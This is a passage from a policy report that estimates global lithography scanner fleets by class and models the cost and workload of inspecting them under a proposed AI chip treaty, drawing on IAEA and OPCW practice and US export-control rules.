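Running the chips is the more serious obstacle for the state. Scher and colleagues think other states could probably find even 10,000 H100s, which draw 7 MW. To match their performance, the 28 nm training programme would draw 47 MW and the 65 nm programme 140 MW, twice as much as 100,000 H100s. Older scanners are harder to track, but the chips they make need more power, which makes the data centre easier to find. The state could divide its chips among 20 sites of 2 to 7 MW each, but the chips would then have to exchange data over long distances.

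### Could better designs make up for older scanners?

One objection is that these figures all depend on old designs, and that a state could do much better by using lower precision or making chips only for inference (running trained models rather than training them). The M40 and the TPU show that design can matter more than the manufacturing process. Huawei's Ascend 950 is a more recent example. It delivers about half the performance of an H100 from 800 mm² of 7 nm-class silicon, while the A100 delivers a third from slightly more. Performance per unit of area is therefore about 65% higher, though some of that gain comes from SMIC's denser process.

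Using lower-precision arithmetic can double a chip's speed. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950 at 2,000 TFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, about the same as the H100's 1,979 in 8-bit. If a model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit, each Ascend 950 can do the work of one H100 running at 8 bits.

Suppose better design and lower precision each doubled the performance of the 28 nm training chip without using more power. Making 10,000 H100-equivalents would then take 1,000 wafers, and running them would take 12 MW, less than twice the power of the H100s. At 65 nm, it would take 5,000 wafers and 36 MW. Under these assumptions, the need for power is a weak safeguard against a small 28 nm programme and a moderate one against a 65 nm programme.

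But comparing peak speeds overstates the value of old chips. Google's first TPU could read its memory at only 34 gigabytes a second, about 1% of the H100's rate. To generate text, a chip has to read a model's parameters over and over, so memory often limits its speed. Measured by memory speed, 215,000 of these TPUs would be worth about 2,200 H100s rather than 10,000. A new 28 nm design could use HBM, but the state would have to obtain it. Dylan Patel calculates that ordinary memory delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second along the same length of chip edge where the latest HBM delivers about 2,500.

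Older processes also fit less computing on each chip, so more data has to move between chips, which is slower than moving it within one. Dylan Patel says that data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between nearby chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. He reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run two large Chinese models about 20 times as fast as the previous Hopper generation at a certain response speed, although their arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

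The comparison between Blackwell and Hopper supports both sides. It shows that arithmetic speed alone can badly understate the gap between two systems. But both chips are made on the same process node, so the gain came from networking and system design, and a state could copy some of that at 28 nm. Huawei already links 384 Ascend chips in one system and plans to link 8,192. The 28 nm training programme would still have to coordinate 160,000 chips, or 40,000 with both improvements.

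28 nm is a plausible fallback for a state with time and money, particularly if it mainly wants to run models. The finest wires on a 28 nm chip are about 90 nm apart, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. A registry that covers immersion scanners would therefore already hinder the easiest way to make these chips. A state without immersion scanners could print each critical layer in two exposures on dry ArF machines. If that added 15 exposures to each wafer, printing 4,000 wafers would still take one scanner less than half a year.

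## How many tools of each class exist and where they are

A state could make a dangerous number of AI chips with a dozen missing scanners. How noticeable the loss would be depends partly on how many machines of that kind exist. A dozen is about 4% of the world's EUV scanners but only about 0.2% of its i-line machines. No maker publishes a full count of machines in use by class, so these percentages are estimates based on sales figures and assumptions about older machines.

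### What the makers sell each year

The most reliable numbers come from ASML, which reports its sales by class. Nikon (2026) gives only its own total and an estimate of the world market. Subtracting both companies' sales from that estimate leaves the machines made by Canon and smaller firms.

| Machines sold | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, standard EUV | 53 | 42 | 44 | Reported |
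| ASML, High-NA EUV | 0 | 2 | 4 | Reported |
| ASML, immersion ArF | 125 | 129 | 131 | Reported |
| ASML, dry ArF | 32 | 28 | 16 | Reported |
| ASML, KrF | 184 | 152 | 78 | Reported |
| ASML, i-line | 55 | 65 | 54 | Reported |
| Nikon, all classes | Not given | 28 | 27 | Reported, for years ending the following March |
| Canon and others, all classes | Not given | 180–230 | 215–250 | By subtraction |
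| World, all classes | Not given | 625 | 570 | Nikon's estimate |

The figure for Canon and others is a range because Nikon doesn't say whether its market estimate includes refurbished machines. Canon makes only KrF and i-line machines, so most of the machines in that figure probably belong to those two classes. ASML sold 132 KrF and i-line machines in 2025, while Canon and the others sold at least 215 machines. A registry built from ASML's records alone would therefore miss more than half of the KrF and i-line machines sold that year.

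ASML's records are much more complete for immersion scanners, though estimates of its market share differ. The American Enterprise Institute puts it at 90%, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives 98.7%. Nikon would sell about 15 immersion scanners a year if the first figure is right and about two if the second is. Nikon's total of 27 for all classes is compatible with either.

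ASML's unit sales are not an exact count of new machines, because they include machines that ASML bought back, refurbished and resold (38 in 2024 and 27 in 2025, according to ASML). Used systems brought in €576 million in 2025, or about €21 million each. That is well above the average price of a KrF machine, so the 27 probably included some immersion scanners as well as older types. Unit sales can also leave out new machines that have shipped, because ASML counts a new model as sold only after the customer has accepted the installed machine. More than six High-NA machines may therefore have left its factory by the end of 2025.

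### How many machines are in use

The table estimates how many machines were in use at the end of 2025 by adding up decades of sales and subtracting the machines that owners have scrapped. Only the second column is firm. The third and fourth are assumptions about how many machines ASML sold each year before 2023 and how many machines from other makers are still running. The final column also applies ASML's 95% survival estimate to its own machines.

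| Tool class | ASML sales, 2023–2025 | Assumed ASML sales before 2023 | Assumed machines from other makers | Estimated total in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 145 | 25–30 a year from 2017 | 0 | 250–310 |
| Immersion ArF | 385 | 60–85 a year from 2007 | 150–300 | 1,400–2,000 |
| Dry ArF | 76 | 15–30 a year from 2001 | 100–300 | 500–1,000 |
| KrF | 414 | 50–80 a year from 1996 | 800–2,000 | 2,500–4,500 |
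| i-line | 174 | 30–60 a year from 1996 | 3,000–6,000 | 4,000–7,500 |

An estimated 1,400 to 2,000 immersion machines exist. Sales of 60 to 85 a year for sixteen years give 960 to 1,360, and the 385 sold since then bring the total to between 1,345 and 1,745. The estimate then subtracts 5% for scrapped machines and adds Nikon's.

The EUV estimate is the most reliable because nearly half of the machines appear in the last three years of ASML's accounts. The method gives 280 to 310 machines, and the table's lower limit comes from Dylan Patel's estimate of 250 to 300 in use. The i-line estimate is the weakest because most i-line machines came from Nikon and Canon, whose older sales are harder to divide by class, and nobody has published a survival rate for these machines. The true number of i-line machines could lie outside the range.

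The five classes total about 9,000 to 15,000 machines. As a rough check, if makers sold 400 to 600 machines a year for 30 years and three-quarters are still running, there would be 9,000 to 13,500. Resales through ASML inflate the bottom-up estimate slightly, because a scanner that ASML sells twice is counted twice. Used machines were about 9% of ASML's unit sales in 2024 and 2025, which is small compared with the width of the ranges.

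The newest classes are growing fastest. At the 2025 rate of sales, the number of EUV tools in use grows by about a sixth each year and the number of immersion tools by 7 to 9%. ASML's KrF sales fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025 and now add only 2 or 3% a year to the number of KrF tools in use.

### Where the machines are

Five chipmakers own nearly all the EUV scanners: TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel. A few more scanners are in research centres and at newer companies such as Japan's Rapidus. According to ASML's accounts, four customers provided 61% of its sales in 2025.

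Public lists of chip plants rarely show which scanners each plant has, so the number of sites also has to be inferred. Harchandani's figures imply that fabs making flash memory, DRAM and logic at 28 nm or below start 5.4 million wafers a month. If each site starts 50,000 to 100,000, there are 54 to 108 sites. Some makers of slightly older logic chips also own immersion scanners. The world's other fabs start 5.8 million wafers a month and tend to be smaller. If each starts 10,000 to 30,000, there are roughly 190 to 580 of them.

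| Tool class | Estimated sites | Typical owners |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 15–25 | Makers of the most advanced logic and DRAM, research centres |
| Immersion ArF | 60–120 | Makers of DRAM, flash memory and logic at about 28 nm or below |
| Dry ArF | 100–250 | The same plants, plus makers of older logic chips |
| KrF | 250–600 | Most commercial chip plants |
| i-line | 400–1,000 | Nearly all chip plants, sensor and power-chip makers, packaging firms, universities |

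The figures in the dry ArF and i-line rows are rougher than the others because they depend on judgements about how many older plants and laboratories to add. Fabs on the same campus could count as one site or several, depending on how a treaty defines a site.

Many of the plants in the bottom two rows process 200 mm wafers, the standard size before 300 mm. These plants make power chips, sensors and simple controllers, which gain little from finer patterns. ASML's old PAS 5500 machines serve mainly this market. ASML says these machines make around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones. University cleanrooms also use i-line steppers, often old ones, for teaching and research. A registry of every class would therefore include owners who have a single machine and no compliance department.

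The machines are also spread unevenly between countries. ASML reports revenue by the location of its customers' plants, and in 2025 China, Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 80% of it. China accounted for the most, €9.5 billion including services, although it can't buy EUV scanners. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from five large toolmakers, found that China bought most of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024 and most of its dry scanners in 2023 and 2024.

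### China's immersion scanners

The Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), the Washington group behind the most detailed estimate, calculates that Chinese chipmakers acquired 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. That would be about 17 to 25% of all the immersion scanners in the world. Tom's Hardware gives the breakdown:

| Model | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 |
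| NXT:2050i | 22 |
| NXT:2000i | 6 |
| Older or unspecified | 45 |
| Total | 343 |

CTS leaves out scanners in foreign-owned plants in China, so the number on Chinese territory is higher than its count. A treaty that assigned machines to the state where they are located would have to include these scanners.

Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but questions some of the details. ASML has never made a model called the NXT:1980i, and the label probably covers both the original 1980Di and the faster 1980Fi. It is also unclear how many of the scanners still work. CTS estimates that about half of the fleet arrived in 2024 and 2025, with about 90 machines in the first year and 89 in the second.

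ASML's accounts aren't enough to confirm CTS's yearly figures of 90 and 89, but both fall well within the limits that can be calculated from them. China provided 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024, or about €8.9 billion. ASML's worldwide sales of everything except EUV and immersion scanners, including inspection equipment, came to €3.8 billion. If China had bought all of that, it would have spent the other €5.1 billion on immersion scanners, enough for 69 at the average price. If it had bought only immersion scanners, it could have bought 119. The same calculation for 2025 gives a range of 70 to 103. These limits include sales to foreign-owned plants in China, and they would be somewhat higher if Chinese buyers chose cheaper models than average.

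This supports the estimate for the two busiest years but not for the other 164 machines, which have no comparable public check. The American Enterprise Institute also puts the fleet at "several hundred", but its agreement with CTS is weak confirmation if both relied on the same information about China's share of sales. Treaty drafters could reasonably work with a range of 300 to 400 Chinese-owned immersion scanners, but an uncertainty of even 50 machines would matter because ten could be enough for a secret programme.

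China's fleet is probably growing more slowly now. Its share of ASML's system sales fell to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to Tom's Hardware. The Netherlands has required export licences for the NXT:2000i and better models since September 2023 and for the NXT:1980i since September 2024. It can still approve individual sales of the 1980i, which the AI Futures Project describes as China's remaining route to imported immersion scanners. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to close that route.

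### Machines made in China

China has also begun making its own immersion scanners. TrendForce (2026) cites reports that production will reach about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It adds that some critical parts still come from Japan and that delays at local suppliers have slowed production this year.

The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Tom's Hardware says the first machines will go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing on production lines. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025, and Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines by the end of that year. The *Financial Times* compared the design with an ASML model from 2008. Nobody has shown an Aishengna machine in public or published its speed or overlay, and the company hasn't confirmed the reports.

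There are good reasons to doubt the target of 20. In 2023, SMEE announced an immersion scanner that no fab has put to use. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, by Wentz and Lin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that Chinese companies and local governments exaggerate their progress to win money and recognition from Beijing. But Aishengna will have willing customers, since China now requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new fab capacity from domestic suppliers.

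If Aishengna met both targets, its 25 machines would add only about 7% to the Chinese fleet by the end of 2027. They matter for a registry because they would never appear in ASML's or Nikon's sales records. Inspectors would need production records from Aishengna's factory, which they could compare with Japanese exports of critical parts while the company still depends on those parts.

China is further along with the simpler classes. SMEE already sells its 90 nm dry ArF scanner. According to Tom's Hardware, it also won a government contract in December 2025, worth about $16 million, for a KrF scanner with 110 nm resolution and 15 nm overlay. The resolution matches that of ASML's KrF machine, but the overlay error is two and a half times as large. CSIS puts SMEE's share of the world i-line market at 4%. If that is a share of machines rather than revenue, SMEE probably sells about ten i-line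 machines a year.

The only known exception to ASML's monopoly on EUV tools is a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory. Tom's Hardware reports that it produces EUV light but has not yet exposed a wafer. The Chinese government wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

### How well existing records track each class

EUV scanners are the easiest to track, but even their locations have been disputed. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked ASML's executives whether one of the machines had reached China. ASML denied shipping any EUV machine there, according to Verdict, a business news site. The Commerce Department didn't say whether it had evidence, and the report didn't make clear what information would settle the question.

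ASML should know where it delivered each scanner. Its denial doesn't by itself rule out that a customer later moved one, but a move would be hard to hide because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and would leave an empty space in the former owner's cleanroom. There are about 300 scanners at perhaps 20 sites, so governments could settle the question by checking every one. A registry would give them an agreed list to check against and the right to inspect the scanners.

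Immersion scanners are harder to trace reliably. Export licences now record new sales from the Netherlands, and in November 2025 the European Union extended the licence requirement to all its members. ASML's engineers can also provide information from their service visits. The American Enterprise Institute says that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this at the plants in China. The institute and the MATCH Act's sponsors want to stop this servicing to limit China's chip production. Stopping it would also mean that ASML no longer regularly sees where the machines are.

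Chinese fabs are already preparing for that possibility. According to Tom's Hardware, they have used independent engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines, and the NXT:1980Di is readily available second-hand. The serial number on a scanner assembled from several others may belong to only one of them, so inspectors would need to record major components, such as the lens and the wafer stage, as well as the machine itself.

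Machines in older classes have changed hands more often, and their makers know less about them. SemiAnalysis traces the KrF class back to a Nikon machine from 1988 and notes that the 2023 agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to restrict lithography exports doesn't cover technology that old. Sales of such machines may therefore leave no licence record. ASML has no general commitment to buy its machines back, and it acknowledges in its accounts that customers or third parties could install some systems without its help.

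ASML and Nikon together sold 32 refurbished machines in their latest financial years. The total second-hand trade is probably much larger. If each KrF and i-line machine changed owners only once every 25 years, those two classes alone would produce 260 to 480 sales a year, many of them through brokers or directly between fabs. The House committee has proposed that toolmakers sell only to final users, notify the US government of exports and fit location trackers to equipment bound for China. Those measures would help track new machines, but a machine that has already been resold would enter the registry only if its current owner declared it.

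## What it would cost to inspect each class

A treaty can usefully list only as many machines as its inspectors can check. Inspectors travel to plants, so a large class of machines concentrated in a few plants may be easier to check than a smaller class spread over many. The estimates below combine the likely numbers of machines and plants with the workloads of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants.

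### What inspectors would do at a scanner

A visit would start with the plant's list of scanners and a floor plan. Inspectors would walk through the cleanroom and the rooms around it, looking for machines missing from the list. At each scanner, they would:

1. Read the serial numbers on the frame, lens and wafer stage, and compare them with the registry.
2. Check any seals or sensors from earlier visits, such as a seal that breaks if someone unbolts the machine from the floor.
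3. Copy the counts of wafers exposed and light pulses fired since the last visit.
4. Compare those counts with the plant's declared output.

If a plant declares 20,000 wafers of 28 nm chips a month, each with ten immersion exposures, its immersion scanners should record about 200,000 exposures a month. If they record 420,000, the extra 220,000 would be enough for 5,000 wafers of 7 nm-class chips at 44 exposures each. With dies like those of Huawei's Ascend 950, those wafers would provide about 60,000 H100-equivalents. Test wafers and repeated exposures explain small differences, but they wouldn't normally double the total.

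A plant could falsify its wafer logs, but it would have to make the pulse counts match, which is harder where ASML already collects those counts to bill for maintenance.

### What nuclear and chemical inspections cost

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The verifications covered more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to an Egyptian news report, Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. That averages about two verifications per site.

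Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such sites in 2023 and carried out just over 3,000 verifications. That is an average of about 4.7 days per verification.

In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or about €12,000 for each day in the field. Only €68.6 million goes to the three divisions that run inspections. Most of the rest pays for instruments, computing, laboratories, information analysis and management. A chip registry wouldn't need to analyse uranium samples, but it would need most of the other functions, so €12,000 a day is a reasonable guide to its costs. That figure excludes voluntary contributions from governments, so the true cost is higher.

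The OPCW has a much smaller industry inspection programme. It planned 200 inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic, and most were at plants making ordinary organic chemicals.

Like chemical plants, fabs are commercial businesses with valuable secrets, and they make legal products on equipment that could also make forbidden ones. They also contain large objects that inspectors can count, seal and film, as nuclear facilities do. Counting scanners is easier than measuring nuclear material, which can be a powder, liquid or gas. But fabs often add, upgrade and rearrange machines, so their floor plans go out of date quickly.

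### A model of the workload

The yearly workload depends on five numbers:

inspector-days = visits per year × (sites × days per site + scanners × days per scanner)

The base case uses these assumptions:

- Each site receives two visits a year, about the IAEA's average.
- Each visit takes four inspector-days regardless of the number of scanners. Two inspectors spend two days on entry procedures, records and the search for undeclared machines.
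- Each scanner adds one hour, or an eighth of a day. Nobody has published a trial of such an inspection, so this is a guess.
- The numbers of sites and scanners are the midpoints of the earlier estimates. Plants with finer classes of scanner also have the coarser ones, so the 20 EUV sites are among the 90 immersion sites.

| Scope | Sites | Scanners | Days for sites | Days for scanners | Total inspector-days a year | Range | Yearly cost |
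|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV only | 20 | 280 | 160 | 70 | 230 | 180–280 | €3m |
| EUV and immersion | 90 | 1,980 | 720 | 495 | 1,215 | 890–1,540 | €15m |
| All ArF and EUV | 175 | 2,730 | 1,400 | 683 | 2,083 | 1,340–2,830 | €25m |
| Every class | 700 | 11,980 | 5,600 | 2,995 | 8,595 | 5,360–11,830 | €103m |

The range reflects only uncertainty about how many sites and scanners there are. A visit takes about six inspector-days on average, somewhat more than an IAEA verification.

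The EUV-only cost estimate is probably too low, because even a tiny inspectorate needs a headquarters, secure computers and lawyers. The estimate for EUV and immersion is more realistic, and involves 180 visits a year, slightly fewer than the OPCW's industry programme. Covering every class would take 1,400 visits and about 60% as many field days as the IAEA's entire nuclear workload.

The chip industry could easily afford any of these inspections. Inspecting every class for a year would cost less than half the price of one standard EUV scanner. Persuading governments to pay might be harder. The IAEA's member states rejected an inflation adjustment of 3.8% a year for 2026 and 2027 and froze its regular budget at €442.1 million, even though the agency expected more work.

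Finding trained staff could also delay a broad registry. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA says that 11 new inspectors completed its six-month introductory course in the year to June 2025. If each inspector spent 100 days a year in plants, a registry of EUV and immersion tools would need about 12 inspectors, while a registry of every class would need 86. At the IAEA's recent rate, training 12 inspectors would take about one year and training 86 would take about eight.

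### How often inspectors need to visit

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their base values.

| Assumption | Range tried | Inspector-days, EUV and immersion | Inspector-days, every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | None | 1,215 | 8,595 |
| Visits per year | 1 to 12 | 610–7,290 | 4,300–51,570 |
| Inspector-days per site visit | 2 to 8 | 855–1,935 | 5,800–14,200 |
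| Time per scanner | 15 minutes to 4 hours | 845–2,700 | 6,350–17,580 |
| Number of sites | 60–120, or 400–1,000 | 975–1,455 | 6,200–11,000 |
| Number of scanners | 1,650–2,310, or 8,650–15,310 | 1,130–1,300 | 7,760–9,430 |

The inspection workload depends mostly on how often inspectors visit. Monthly visits to EUV and immersion sites would take about half as many field days as the IAEA's current work. Monthly visits to every site would take nearly four times as many as the IAEA's work, so the older classes are too large to inspect often. Inspectors could still visit all 700 sites once every five years in 860 inspector-days a year, fewer than they would need to visit the 90 immersion sites every six months.

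How often inspectors should visit depends on how soon a missing scanner becomes dangerous. At the realistic rate estimated earlier, one immersion scanner can supply 10,000 H100-equivalents in 24 days. But a secret fab would first have to install the scanner and then wait up to six months for finished wafers. Inspectors who visit the original plant every six months would therefore have a good chance of discovering the loss before the secret fab finished many chips.

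A declared plant could under-report its output without any such preparation. Huawei's suppliers make 10,000 H100-equivalents about every four days, so inspectors who visit every six months could arrive long after the chips had left. They could still detect the under-reporting from exposure counts, but they would need continuous monitoring to stop the chips from leaving.

### Old machines are cheap to add, but old plants are expensive

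In the base case, site visits account for 59% of the work if inspections cover EUV and immersion scanners, and 65% if they cover every class. The total work therefore depends somewhat more on the number of sites than on the number of scanners. Checking scanners would become the larger share if each one took more than about an hour and a half for EUV and immersion, or nearly two hours for every class.

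The difference is clearer when a treaty adds KrF scanners to a registry of EUV and immersion scanners. Fabs making memory and logic at 28 nm or below process about half the world's wafers, so suppose that half the KrF scanners, 1,750, are in plants that inspectors already visit. Checking them would take another 440 inspector-days a year and cost about €5 million. The other 1,750 would be in about 335 more plants. Checking those would take 3,120 inspector-days a year and cost about €37 million, seven times as much for the same number of machines. Even if each scanner took four hours to check, the second group would cost two and a half times as much as the first.

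The i-line class includes the sites that would take the most inspection time per tool. A university with one old stepper would need 8.25 inspector-days a year, as much as checking 33 additional scanners in a plant that inspectors already visit.

A registry could include the KrF and i-line machines in immersion plants at modest cost. Their exposure counts would help inspectors check how many wafers the plant makes. Extending regular visits to plants that have only older machines is a separate decision and would cost much more.

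### Costs to the plants

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry. For fabs, the exposure logs would be especially sensitive because they show how many times each wafer passes through a scanner and can reveal how much work the plant has to repeat. A competitor could use this to estimate the plant's costs and learn how it divides difficult layers between masks.

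Inspectors could copy only each scanner's totals and leave the detailed logs in sealed storage at the plant. But they would still need to know how many exposures each product requires, so the plant would have to disclose that number, perhaps as an average across its products. In the earlier example, inspectors could recognise the extra 220,000 exposures only because they knew the plant's normal chips needed ten each.

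Cleanroom access is a smaller problem. Inspectors would need protective suits and training, and staff would have to clean the inspectors' equipment before it entered. Plants might also insist that inspectors use the site's cameras, since competitors could learn from photographs which other machines the plant has and their layout.

Inspections should cause little lost production. If a plant stopped every scanner for one hour at each of two visits, it would lose about 0.02% of the year's scanner time. If it then needed a full day to requalify each scanner, the loss would rise to about 0.5%. Reading a serial number or copying a counter shouldn't normally require a stop, so the lower figure is a better guide. The bigger danger is an accident, such as an inspector contaminating a batch of wafers, and the treaty would need to specify who pays for the damage.

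### False alarms

Inspectors could spend more time sorting out poor records than making routine visits. If an owner resold, rebuilt or scrapped an old stepper without reporting it, the mismatch with the registry would look like a possible violation until someone explained it.

Suppose that 10% of KrF and i-line entries contain an error, compared with 1% of EUV and immersion entries, and that each error takes two inspector-days to resolve. These rates are hypothetical, but the gap in machine numbers between the two groups is real.

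| | EUV and immersion | KrF and i-line |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 1,980 | 9,250 |
| Innocent mismatches | 20 | 925 |
| Inspector-days to resolve them | 40 | 1,850 |
| Chance that a mismatch is a real diversion, if 12 scanners are missing | 38% | 1.3% |

In this example, resolving errors about older machines would take more time than all routine inspections of EUV and immersion scanners. Inspectors might also start to dismiss mismatches, because nearly all would be harmless, and a state could then hide a real diversion among the errors.

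National authorities could correct many errors before inspectors saw them. The UK Government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how the government gathers information from companies, universities and public bodies, then sends the OPCW a declaration of the past year's activities within 90 days of the year's end. A similar office could check each country's scanner records, but this would not help if the government itself were cheating.

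Correct records also wouldn't prove that a country had no other machines. In 2025, 138 states had both comprehensive agreements with the IAEA and its stronger inspection rules, but the agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them, according to Sada El-Balad. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material or activities. A registry's inspectors would face the same problem with old scanners that were never listed.

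### Cheaper ways to check

Remote monitoring could replace some visits. The IAEA says that sending data from instruments to its offices saves inspectors from collecting it on site and gives early warning when equipment deteriorates. It reports that its surveillance, measurement and electronic seal systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. It has also approved, at seven Canadian facilities, image-recognition software that substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing pictures.

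Fitting sensors to every scanner would be expensive. If a tamper-resistant sensor cost €20,000 to buy and install, fitting one to every EUV and immersion scanner would cost about €40 million. Covering every class would cost €240 million, close to the €259 million the IAEA has spent on its entire inventory of safeguards equipment. The sensors would also need maintenance and eventual replacement.

Watching the exits would be cheaper, since even a dismantled scanner fills many crates. With four cameras per plant, the 90 immersion sites would need 360 cameras, about a quarter as many as the IAEA already operates, and all 700 sites would need 2,800. The IAEA has a similar system for stored nuclear material, in use at five facilities by the end of 2024, in which lasers detect anyone entering a protected area so that inspectors don't have to seal each container. The cameras would show whether a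 scanner had left, but not what the scanners inside were printing, so inspectors would still need exposure counts.

Governments could start with visits and later add technology that reports each tool's location. Scher and Thiergart, writing about locating AI chips, note that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that chips that report their own locations probably need better protection against tampering.

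Random sampling saves less work than the sample size suggests. To have a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 12 missing scanners, inspectors would have to check about 22% of the machines, whatever the size of the class. That is roughly 440 machines for EUV and immersion, and 2,650 for all classes combined. Those 2,650 would be spread across most of the 700 sites. If inspectors still visited every site twice a year and checked a random 22% of the scanners each time, the total workload for all classes would fall by only 27%.

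Inspectors could save more by sampling remotely. They could choose a scanner at random and give the plant an hour to show its serial numbers and counters on live video, with a code in view to prove that the video wasn't recorded earlier. This would work well for a university with one stepper, but inspectors would occasionally need to visit to make sure the video was genuine.

Manufacturers' service records may be the best substitute for inspections of immersion scanners. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which matches the two inspections a year in the base case. If makers' engineers serviced all 1,700 machines at that rate, they would make 3,400 visits a year, more than the IAEA's total number of field verifications. At each visit, they could record the date and the machine's serial number, location and pulse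 count at little extra cost. With reliable records, inspectors could visit EUV and immersion plants once a year instead of twice, which would halve the workload to about 610 inspector-days.

The six-month figure comes from a policy paper that argues for cutting off Chinese fabs' access to servicing, not from a published maintenance schedule. The interval probably varies with the scanner model and how heavily the fab uses the machine. Because Chinese fabs can rebuild some scanners without ASML, a scanner can miss a service visit from its maker and still be working. If 5% of immersion scanners were overdue for service for innocent reasons, inspectors would have about 85 to investigate.

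Using these records would also require contracts that let ASML share service information, and plants that considered its engineers informants might try harder to do without them. A plant could allow normal servicing and still hide what it made, unless the engineers also reported exposure counts. The records would be least useful for old KrF and i-line machines, because many owners repair these themselves or hire independent firms.

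## Drawing the line by resolution or overlay

A treaty could list lithography machines by class, such as "immersion ArF", or by performance, such as "any machine that can print features of 45 nm or less". A performance limit would cover new kinds of machine without an amendment, and a state couldn't escape it by renaming a product. But inspectors would have to know each machine's performance, which is harder to check than its light source. Most experience with such limits comes from export controls meant to stop China from making advanced chips.

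### The US entry for lithography machines

US export rules give each controlled item a number, and the strictest entry for machines that project patterns onto wafers is 3B001.f.1. The agency that maintains the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), rewrote this entry in October 2023. Under the new text, a scanner or stepper needed a licence for China if it met either of these conditions:

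- Its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm.
- Its light source has a wavelength of 193 nm or longer, it can print features of 45 nm or less, and its overlay error is 2.4 nm or less when the same machine prints both layers.

The first condition covers EUV. The second has two overlay bands, one for errors up to 1.50 nm and one for errors above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm. US rules normally reach a foreign-made machine only if it contains more than a minimum share of US parts. The bureau removed that minimum for the upper band, so a machine with any US content was covered if it was going to be used to make advanced chips. The bureau exempted machines from countries that had put those machines on their own control lists.

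In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) moved the upper band to a new entry, 3B993, which has lighter restrictions. It said the equipment in that band also has "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production". Fourteen months earlier, it had said that the equipment it was adding to the list was used only for advanced logic chips, with limited exceptions. The change suggests that an overlay limit of 2.4 nm doesn't separate plants that make advanced chips from plants that don't.

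The US list also has a much broader entry, 3B991, which covers wafer lithography machines with a wavelength below 400 nm, including dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines. An exporter can generally send these machines to China without a licence, but needs one if the buyer will use them in a facility that makes advanced chips. US controls therefore depend on where a machine will be used as well as on how well it performs. The bureau treats each building as a separate facility, but warns exporters to be suspicious if a building that makes older chips is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips.

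### How one constant decides whether immersion tools count

The bureau asks exporters to calculate, rather than measure, the smallest feature a machine can print. They use the Rayleigh formula with a fixed value, K, in place of k1. The table gives the results for two values of K.

| Tool class and NA | Feature size at K = 0.35 | Feature size at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion ArF, 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
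| Dry ArF, 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| KrF, 0.93 | 93 nm | 67 nm |
| KrF, 0.80 | 109 nm | 78 nm |

With a limit of 45 nm, the rule covers immersion tools if K is 0.25 but not if K is 0.35. According to Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce*, the US rules of October 2022 used 0.35. The October 2023 and December 2024 rules use 0.25. Immersion scanners can print 38 nm features, so the old constant made them look coarser than they are, and the new one makes them look slightly finer.

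At K = 0.35, no immersion scanner could have met the test, because water limits the numerical aperture to about 1.44, which would give a feature size of 47 nm. At K = 0.25, any 193 nm machine with an aperture of at least 1.07 meets it. Dry machines can't, because an aperture in air can't exceed 1. The newer formula therefore separates immersion ArF machines from dry ones.

Graphien objects that lithography engineers use the formula the other way round. They already know the size of the features on the mask, and they calculate k1 to see how hard those features will be to print. Graphien thinks a rule meant to limit resolution should state a maximum lens aperture instead. The bureau has since used an aperture threshold in a different entry. Its December 2024 rule covers instruments that measure a wafer's shape to improve overlay on immersion scanners with an aperture above 1.3.

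### Two ways to measure overlay

The resolution test classifies every modern immersion scanner the same way, but an overlay test divides them into two groups. The US rules use "dedicated chuck overlay", another name for single-machine overlay. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer.

Matched-machine overlay reflects normal production better than single-machine overlay, because fabs usually send a wafer to any of several matched scanners. Graphien says using matched machines instead of one nearly doubles the error, but ASML's figures for the NXT:2100i imply an increase of only about 45%, from 0.9 nm on one machine to 1.3 nm on matched machines.

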